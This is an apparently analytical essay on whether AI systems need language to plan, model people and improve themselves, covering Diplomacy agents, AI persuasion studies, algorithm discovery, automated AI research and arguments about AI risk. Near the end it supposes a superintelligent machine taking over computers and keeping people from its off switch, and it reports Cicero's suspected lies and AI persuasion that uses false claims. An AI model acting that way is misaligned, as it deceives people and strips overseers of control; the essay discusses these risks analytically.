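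In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

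Horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work, where instructions are vaguer than in METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was four hours. But performance on real work is improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October.

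### What language adds to a plan

MuZero can search and predict without language, and Fast Downward searches better than o1-preview did. Language models have a different advantage, which is easiest to see in an ordinary job, such as arranging a museum trip for 60 pupils at a head teacher's request.

The head teacher can ask for the museum trip in one sentence. To give MuZero the same goal, someone would have to write a reward that covered everything that matters, including things the head teacher wouldn't think to mention, such as bringing all 60 children back. Specifying the goal with a photograph of the children in the museum would also leave things out, such as whether their parents had agreed to the trip.

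A language model can also divide the job of organising a school trip into booking a coach, collecting permission slips and arranging lunches, because people have written many lists like this. It can probably also account for the deposit the coach company requires and use the museum's booking page. MuZero would have to learn all this by arranging thousands of trips in a simulator, and no existing simulator models parents' behaviour well.

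Not all of this requires language in principle. A designer can build broad goals into a machine as rewards, and a system with enough practice might learn to divide tasks by detecting, for instance, that every successful route through a building passes through the same door. Knowledge of human institutions is harder to separate from language because a permission slip, for example, is a text. But only some settings, such as schools, require this knowledge, and an agent in a world without paperwork could plan well without it.

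In practice, language is by far the easiest way to give a machine new goals and knowledge of how people do things, but the machine may not need to search for a plan in words. For example, a language model could turn a head teacher's request to organise a school trip into a formal problem and leave the search to a planning program like Fast Downward. That program could quickly work out which children should go on which coach, but only after the language model had added the requirement that children who get travel sick sit near the front.

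## Can an AI system understand people without language?

An AI system might be good at predicting what people do but bad at representing what they believe. It might also be good at influencing people through conversation but bad at both of the others. For example, a program organising a school trip could predict from past years' records that a tenth of parents will return their permission slips late, without representing anything those parents think. To work out that one father won't bring his daughter on Friday because he believes the trip is on Monday, it would have to represent his belief. Talking a nervous mother into letting her son go would take a third ability, persuasion.

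### The false-belief test and sign language

In the standard false-belief test, a child predicts where a character will look for a toy that was moved while the character was away. The character's belief has to be false because otherwise a child who knew nothing about beliefs could answer correctly by pointing to the toy. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* reports that some children pass at three, earlier than usual, when the test puts less strain on memory and attention.

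A deaf person who knows little language might fail a false-belief test only because they don't understand the question, so researchers have designed versions that use hardly any words. Pyers and Senghas, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), gave one to deaf people in Nicaragua, where deaf schoolchildren had recently created a new sign language. Scientific American describes the test as a series of pictures about two boys and a toy, which is moved from under a bed while one boy is away. The person completes the story by choosing a picture of that boy returning to look either under the bed or in the toy's new place.

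Adults who had learned an early, rudimentary form of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and failed the test. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. Because these adults had already spent many years among other people, Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not. Their study can't easily separate the effect of having a sign for "think" from the effect of the conversations that such signs make possible.

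Homesigners, the deaf adults who made up their own gestures, have even less language. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience could work out what another person sees. They could also recognise a change in their own view of something, but they showed only a limited understanding of other people's false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) concludes that watching other people is not enough to develop this understanding.

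*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes similar delays in deaf children who learn language late. The children did better on false-belief tests if they knew more words and understood sentences like "he thought that the toy was under the bed", even when the tests used very little language. Such a sentence can be true even if the toy is somewhere else, so children may learn from it how to separate a belief from the facts.

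The evidence is mixed. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their test scores. But the test was probably written, so the scores may partly reflect how well they read.

Adults who lose their language do much better on false-belief tests than people who never had much language. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a patient with severe aphasia passed these tests despite hardly being able to use grammar. Most people with aphasia pass them too. So, as Lupyan and colleagues suggest, language may help people develop the ability to represent beliefs, even if they can then use that ability without language.

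### Apes that look ahead

If apes can represent others' false beliefs, language isn't needed even to develop that ability. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues showed apes films in which a person searched for an actor in an ape suit. The actor changed hiding places while the person was away. Eye tracking showed that as the person returned, the apes tended to look first at the place where the person would wrongly expect the actor to be.

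The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that simpler features of the films, such as movements and colours, might have drawn the apes' eyes. Another objection is that the apes may have learned only that people search where they last saw something. A later experiment by Kano's team makes this less likely. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque and others that a similar-looking one was see-through, and they then expected a person behind the barrier to act accordingly. However, apes had failed earlier tests that required them to choose an object instead of just looking, and researchers have had trouble repeating similar eye-tracking results with human infants.

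The rule that people search where they last saw something would work quite well for an ape, but it would fail for a boy whose sister texts him that she has moved his toy. Human beliefs come from many sources besides sight, many of them verbal.

### Diplomacy with and without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, all giving orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but only one player can win outright. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

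A program that learns only by playing against itself does badly in a game that requires cooperating with people, because it may settle on ways of cooperating that people don't use. DORA, which learned this way, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Against six people, it averaged 13 per cent of the total score, slightly less than the one-seventh share it would get if all seven players scored equally.

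Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dealt with this problem in Diplodocus, which plays the version without messages. It begins with a network that imitates the moves people made in past games. Pure imitation predicts too many blunders, so Diplodocus assumes that people compromise between what is usual and what is good for them. In simplified form, it predicts

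$$\text{probability of action } a \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here τ(*a*) is the imitation network's estimate of how often people would choose the action, *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score, and λ is how strongly a player sticks to habit. Suppose people attack in 80 per cent of similar positions and hold back in 20 per cent, but holding back has an expected score 0.1 higher. The formula predicts that a player will hold back 22 per cent of the time if λ is 1, 40 per cent if it is 0.1, and almost always if it is 0.01. Diplodocus uses a mixture of λ values to predict other players and a very low value to choose its own moves.

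Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one AI agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the score and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error were too large to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players also examined the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

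Diplodocus didn't have to keep track of who knew what, because everyone could see the whole board. In the full game, players also exchange private messages, so two of them may secretly agree to attack a third. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, a system built for the full game. Cicero predicts each player's moves using only the messages it has exchanged with that player, so it can expect the victim of a plot to act as if there were no plot. This is rather like passing a false-belief test, except that programmers built in the separation between what different players know.

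Cicero's planning program chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and a language model with 2.7 billion weights turns them into a message. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. These results don't show that Cicero won because of its messages. Comparing its scores with Diplodocus's can't show this either, because the two systems played different people under different conditions.

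In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied 180 games between copies of Cicero. The most useful form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The researchers then ran 24 games with Cicero and human players, who wrote down their intended moves before each round of talks. An attempt at persuasion succeeded if the other player made a suggested move that they hadn't been planning. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it succeeded in persuading people only 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent for people persuading each other.

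The players knew they might be talking to an AI system, which may have made Cicero less persuasive. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken its commitments to people only about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. If distrust was the main reason Cicero was less persuasive, its victories are even better evidence that a system can do well among people without persuading them through conversation.

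### Predicting chess moves and choices

Maia, a chess program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts the move a person will make instead of looking for the best one. Its network resembles AlphaZero's but was trained on millions of online games between people, with separate versions for players of different strengths. Maia predicts the exact move about half the time, more often than much stronger chess programs do. It can predict that a beginner will overlook a threat, even though it was not trained on any text about chess or beginners.

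In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, which they had written out in English. The data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In one experiment, people choose between two slot machines, and in another they judge which of three objects is the odd one out.

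The researchers tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose choices were not in its training data. Their measure of fit implies that Centaur assigned a geometric average probability of about 64 per cent to the choices people made. The figure was 57 per cent for specialised models from psychology and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed the story of a familiar experiment from spaceships to magic carpets, or gave people three options instead of two.

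These percentages can't be compared with Maia's, because a chess player often has dozens of legal moves and many of Centaur's experiments offer only two options. The important difference is that Maia predicts only chess moves, while Centaur can attempt any experiment that someone can describe in English. Even without special training, Llama came close to models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

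Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models human behaviour but leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a more specific criticism, about the spaceship experiment. Suppose a spaceship that usually flies to the red planet flies to the blue planet instead, and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same ship again. A player who thinks about where the ships go will take the other ship, which usually flies to the blue planet. People do some of each, and so does Centaur when it plays by itself. But Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating a ship by where it leads, so it may be reproducing the pattern of people's choices without the reasoning behind them.

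This is a good objection to using Centaur as a theory of the mind. It doesn't prove that Centaur lacks such reasoning, since Yang and colleagues found that an earlier Llama model contained variables nobody had programmed. A system can also use accurate predictions of what people will do whether or not it reaches them in a human way.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

Language models have become far more persuasive than Cicero was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group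 chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included elite debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Four of these debaters were world champions. The persuaders also included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament. The best-performing persuaders could win up to £1,000.

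| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but not significantly, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

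The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it did almost exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

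In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

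The study involved paid volunteers typing to strangers, so a friend or a salesperson talking face to face might do better against an AI. It is also weak evidence of how well the AI understood its listeners. The researchers told it to rely on information, and a persuader who makes 37 claims may hit on one that matters to the listener without working out what the listener believes. Still, at human speed the AI was as persuasive as expert debaters, who presumably had a good idea of what other people think.

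### What only language makes possible

Diplodocus and Maia show that a system can predict people well in a narrow setting without learning any language. So engineers who want to build AI that doesn't model people, as some researchers have proposed, can't rely on leaving out text.

Representing simple false beliefs doesn't seem to require language either. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the behavior of artificial agents by watching them move around a small grid. It learned to predict that an agent would head for an object's old location if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it. A designer can give a machine millions of such scenes, which may make up for the help that human learners get from language.

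Adult human beliefs would be much harder to learn about in this way. Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job because a former employee told her the company is about to close. Silent video could show her reading a message and shaking her head, but a network with no other data would have little chance of inferring why. It would also miss most of what people believe about money, law, religion and one another. The homesigners had human brains and decades of experience watching people, yet most of them still had trouble with a much simpler belief about a hidden object. So language is probably necessary in practice for modelling people in general.

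An AI system needs language to persuade people by talking, but it can influence them without language. A video site's recommendation program could learn from clicks alone that one sort of video keeps teenagers watching after midnight, without information about what the videos were about or what the teenagers thought of them. But without language, it couldn't answer a teenager's reasons for going to bed or make a false promise to one who was about to log off.

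## Can an AI system improve itself without language?

AlphaZero's chess shows that a system can improve greatly through practice without language. But AlphaZero followed a learning rule that people had written, and playing more chess would not have led it to a better one.

An AI system could also improve itself by discovering better algorithms, including ones that speed up its own training. It might one day carry out the whole process of AI research, from choosing a question and designing experiments to interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems have already discovered algorithms both with and without language, and we can compare the two approaches on matrix multiplication.

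### Two searches for a faster method

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Neural networks constantly multiply matrices, so a faster method could make them cheaper to train. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications to find the product of two 4-by-4 matrices, four for each of the 16 numbers in the result.

Extra additions and subtractions can replace some multiplications. For example, the product of the complex numbers a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications to compute directly. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so anyone who has worked out ac and bd needs only one more multiplication.

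In 1969, Volker Strassen found a trick of this kind that multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using the trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The extra additions matter less as matrices get bigger, because the things being multiplied can themselves be large blocks, and blocks take far longer to multiply than to add. If a method needs R multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, then using it on blocks within blocks multiplies N-by-N matrices in a time roughly proportional to

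$$N^{\log_4 R}$$

The ordinary method gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. For 4-by-4 matrices, the board is a 16-by-16-by-16 grid of 0s and 1s, which records which numbers have to be multiplied together and where each product belongs in the answer. In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, multiplies them together much as Smolensky multiplied two lists to bind a name to a role, and subtracts the resulting pattern from the grid. A player who empties the grid in R moves has shown that

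$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Here T is the starting grid, and u, v and w are the three lists chosen in each move. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game means a faster method. AlphaTensor loses a point for every move. Emptying the grid proves that the method is correct, so AlphaTensor can't win with a method that only seems to work.

The game usually has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor learned without text, from its own games and from puzzles with known solutions, which the researchers had made by picking moves at random and adding up their patterns. A single network learned to handle matrices of many sizes, and what it learned about one size helped with others.

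In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied language models to the problem instead. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models read the program, along with earlier attempts and their scores, and suggest changes to the code. Other software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve looked for multiplication methods indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it started with a minimal skeleton of that program and redesigned much of it through 15 changes. The redesigned program then found the new methods.

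| Method | Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices | Number system | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any | 3 |
| Strassen's trick, used twice | 49 | Any | 2.81 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.79 |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | 2.78 |

AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. It doesn't work for ordinary numbers, so it doesn't beat AlphaEvolve's 48. AlphaEvolve's method gives exact answers for real numbers, according to a note quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, but it uses complex numbers in the intermediate steps. Since a complex multiplication can take three real ones, the method probably wouldn't reduce the number of real multiplications.

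Researchers soon removed this drawback. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a method that doesn't need complex numbers. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works in any number system where one can divide by 2. That excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0.

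In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different methods that use 49 multiplications and none that use 48. But Fawzi and colleagues limited AlphaTensor's moves to a fixed set of numbers, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it may have been unable to find AlphaEvolve's method. The difference of one multiplication is therefore poor evidence that language helps to find better algorithms.

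AlphaEvolve's main advantage over AlphaTensor is that it can be applied to a wider range of problems. To use AlphaTensor on a different kind of problem, someone would first have to turn that problem into a similar game. AlphaEvolve needs only a program and an automatic way of scoring it, though a person still decides what the score should reward. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer for about 75 per cent of them and beat it for about 20 per cent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using it to rewrite a program that searches for a better proven bound on the exponent. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, which is self-improvement in a literal sense.

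### A learning rule that nobody wrote

A system can also discover a better way to learn. In most reinforcement learning, people write the rule for how an agent changes after a reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) replaces this rule with a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent changes. The network starts with random weights, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. Many agents then train with the same network, each in its own game, while an algorithm calculates how to alter the network so that the agents would do better. After enough rounds, the network trains agents well.

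Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then trained another, Disco103, on all three collections, and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that their rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing rules, and that training on more games, and more varied ones, improved them. The researchers had assigned no meaning to some of the agents' predictions, but these contained information about coming events, such as large rewards.

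This is good evidence that a system can discover a general learning rule without natural language. But the agents that use the rule are narrow, because a new agent must be trained for each new game. People also chose the games and wrote the procedure that improved the rule. If they had rewarded the wrong thing, more training would have made the rule better at producing agents that did the wrong thing.

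### Automating AI research

The AI companies' figures on automated research are all about language models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

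Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

Claude could lead a large share of the work without making research much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for reviewing it, running experiments and deciding what to do next. Even if Claude did the coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks.

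METR estimated the overall effect after studying Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher because it included data from unreleased models.

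METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of this estimate too. If both central estimates are right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so.

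Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details might help other developers go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which leaves out a good deal of research.

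Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the harder kind of research. They gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind a different unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using Claude, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers by the standards of a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

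The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing. Their judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they worked, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One of the human authors called it "highly non-scientific" to draw a general negative conclusion from a few failed attempts.

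The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models might do better. But Claude Opus 4.8 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the results suggest that mastering language is not enough for good research judgement.

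### Does research itself need language?

A system without language would have trouble with AI research as people do it now. Papers are mostly in English. Code is in formal languages, but its comments, error messages and manuals are in natural language, and so are the instructions researchers get from their managers. A system that could use none of this would have to rediscover decades of work. Language is therefore very useful in practice, but perhaps only because people did the earlier research and wrote it down for one another.

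DiscoRL already does a small part of AI research without English, and I see no reason in principle why a system couldn't do much more. Such a system could have its own computers, a collection of simulated worlds, and the single aim of designing networks that learn new tasks quickly. It would change a design, train the network, measure how well it learns, and keep the change if it helps. People need to publish papers partly because one researcher can't copy another's memory. The system wouldn't have to, because it could store its results as numbers and pass them to its successor.

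Such a system would still need a way to record why an experiment failed. The right next step depends on whether the idea was wrong or the test was too small, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often confused the two. A single score can't show the difference, so the system would need records with separate parts for the idea, the test and the result. Like the travel-planning program's records, these wouldn't have to be in English, and Claude made the mistake despite being fluent in English.

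An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Developers could train one model only on program code, after removing every comment and replacing meaningful names such as `learning_rate` with arbitrary ones such as `x7`. They would train a second model on the same code with the comments and names left in. Both would then try to make small networks learn faster, with only a score to guide them. If the first model did nearly as well as the second, the formal content of the code would be what matters. If it did much worse, the second model's advantage would come from the explanations people wrote in natural language. The first model would still benefit from human discoveries, though, because people wrote the code.

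### Why humans outran other apes

Humans are the only species known to have gained far more knowledge than its relatives, so people often use them to predict how fast AI could improve. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe this growth mainly to culture, and less to individual cleverness. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that fed the local Yandruwandha people, who knew how to prepare it. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a method that many generations had worked out.

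Lupyan and colleagues cite Henrich to support their view that human intelligence depends less on the power of individual minds than on language and the rest of culture. People can learn to prepare a fern by watching, so culture doesn't depend entirely on language. But it is hard to show someone what to do in a drought that comes once in fifty years, and language lets people pass on such knowledge before anyone needs it.

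If language and culture explain most of the human advantage, language models have already received much of it, because they learn from the written record of thousands of years of culture. On this view, they can't get the same gain a second time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could quickly become far more intelligent than people, reads the precedent differently. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he uses human evolution as evidence that improvements in a mind can have very large returns. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have built spacecraft. So a modest improvement in an AI system's design might also bring a sudden, enormous gain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes didn't learn to talk, so culture can't fully explain the human advantage; something about the human brain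 made it possible to use that culture.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this kind of argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He pointed out that evolution had not mainly selected chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, do science or build up culture. Their brains may therefore have been much worse at these things than brains of that size could be, and a fairly small shift in selection could make a huge difference. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find most of the easy gains early. Christiano therefore expected AI progress to be very fast but mostly continuous.

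The essay *How special are human brains among animal brains?* (2020) asks whether human brains differ in kind from those of other animals or are mostly scaled-up versions of them. It suggests that mastery of language may account for much of the apparent difference. The first species to master language would then have been far ahead of the rest, even if its brain was not very unusual. If this is right, the gap between humans and other animals gives us less reason to expect a similar jump whenever a mind gets slightly better.

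Christiano's reply is strong where developers know which abilities to select for. But companies trained language models to predict text, and many of the resulting abilities surprised them. They might also fail to notice that an ability is missing until a new model has it. Research judgement could be one such ability. In the ten-week project, faster coding could save at most four weeks. But if an AI system's judgement became just good enough for people to stop checking it, the system could also take over most of the reviewing and deciding, and the project would take little longer than its experiments. Research could then speed up abruptly after only a small improvement in the system.

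So far, Anthropic's progress looks more like what Christiano expected, since a doubling of speed over about a year is fast but not a sudden leap. But people were still making the important decisions during that time, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if they no longer had to.

The ability to copy what a neural network has learned may be a further threshold beyond language. Humans have to put what they learn into words or actions before others can learn it, and much gets lost. Developers can copy a network's weights exactly, so a million copies could at once have whatever one copy learned through training. Developers make only limited use of this today, because they usually update a model's weights in separate rounds of training and not while it works.

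A system without language would not yet have crossed the older threshold. Suppose AMI Labs built a robot that learned about as well as a chimpanzee from video and practice alone, and then trained it on most of the text on the internet. Within months, the robot might gain much of what human culture took thousands of years to accumulate. If so, its earlier rate of progress would be a very poor guide to its rate of progress after that training.

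## If language or concepts are necessary, does the case for AI risk fail?

A robot that went from a chimpanzee's abilities to something like a person's within months might keep improving. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then build still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it, and many people now fear that it wouldn't be.

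Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual argument for this fear roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

A superintelligent machine would be far better than people at almost everything, and an existential risk is one that could end in human extinction. The premise about goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though his own version is more careful. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, and claims only that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A woman who saves money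 to buy a boat has the instrumental goal of saving and perhaps the final goal of enjoying herself.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself imply that AI is dangerous, since it also allows for a superintelligent machine with good goals. People who worry about AI add that very different final goals would lead to the same few instrumental ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, mentions self-preservation, self-improvement and getting resources. Suppose a superintelligent machine's final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It could prove more with more computers, and it can't prove any more if someone switches it off, so it has reason to take over other people's computers and keep people away from the switch.

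The premise that a superintelligence would definitely be out of human control is stronger than the argument needs, because a fair chance of losing control is enough for a risk. In an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon conceded that the argument might work without that premise.

Neither premise of the argument for AI risk mentions language or concepts. If general intelligence requires language, superintelligent machines are impossible only if machines can't have language. If it requires concepts, that is reassuring only if machines can't form them or if having them would make a machine behave well. So anyone who argues from necessity against AI risk needs a further claim. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can't master language, while Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine able to think broadly enough to escape our control could also question its goals.

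### Landgrebe and Smith on dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith argue, for three reasons, that no machine could master human dialogue. One is that dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. In snakes and ladders, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the roll of the dice. Mathematicians call this the Markov property, and it makes a process much easier to model. Conversation lacks it, because what someone means by "the other one" may depend on a remark from ten minutes ago. Landgrebe and Smith put conversation in the same class as the brain and the global climate, and argue that no system in that class can be modelled mathematically.

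Language models avoid the problem by treating the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length, as the present state. The next word then depends on all of it, so the model can connect "the other one" with the earlier remark. Scientists also make useful climate models, although nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day fifty years from now.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that developers could never collect enough data, because conversations vary as much as human culture does. In 2019, they thought recorded interviews were too stylised to help much and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa were useless. But a model doesn't need an example of every conversation if it can recombine what it has learned, as Lake and Baroni's later network did with new instructions. Language models also learn mostly from ordinary text, much of which isn't dialogue.

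Their best reason is that a speaker's words leave out much of what a listener needs to know. Ragnar Fjelland, in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), describes one of their examples, how long to pause in a conversation. The right length depends on things like whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and whether the other person has just looked at their phone. A model that receives only text has no access to this information. But it can often infer that a guest who says "it's cold in here" wants someone to close the window, because people have written so much about what other people mean. And the lack of a camera or microphone isn't a mathematical barrier.

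In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith could say that nothing close to human dialogue had been achieved. Since then, GPT-4.5 has passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test, and Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI system more persuasive than champion debaters. These results don't prove that machines have mastered every kind of dialogue, and the older GPT-4 failed Temtsin's untimed test. But they are much better than one would expect if dialogue could not be modelled mathematically.

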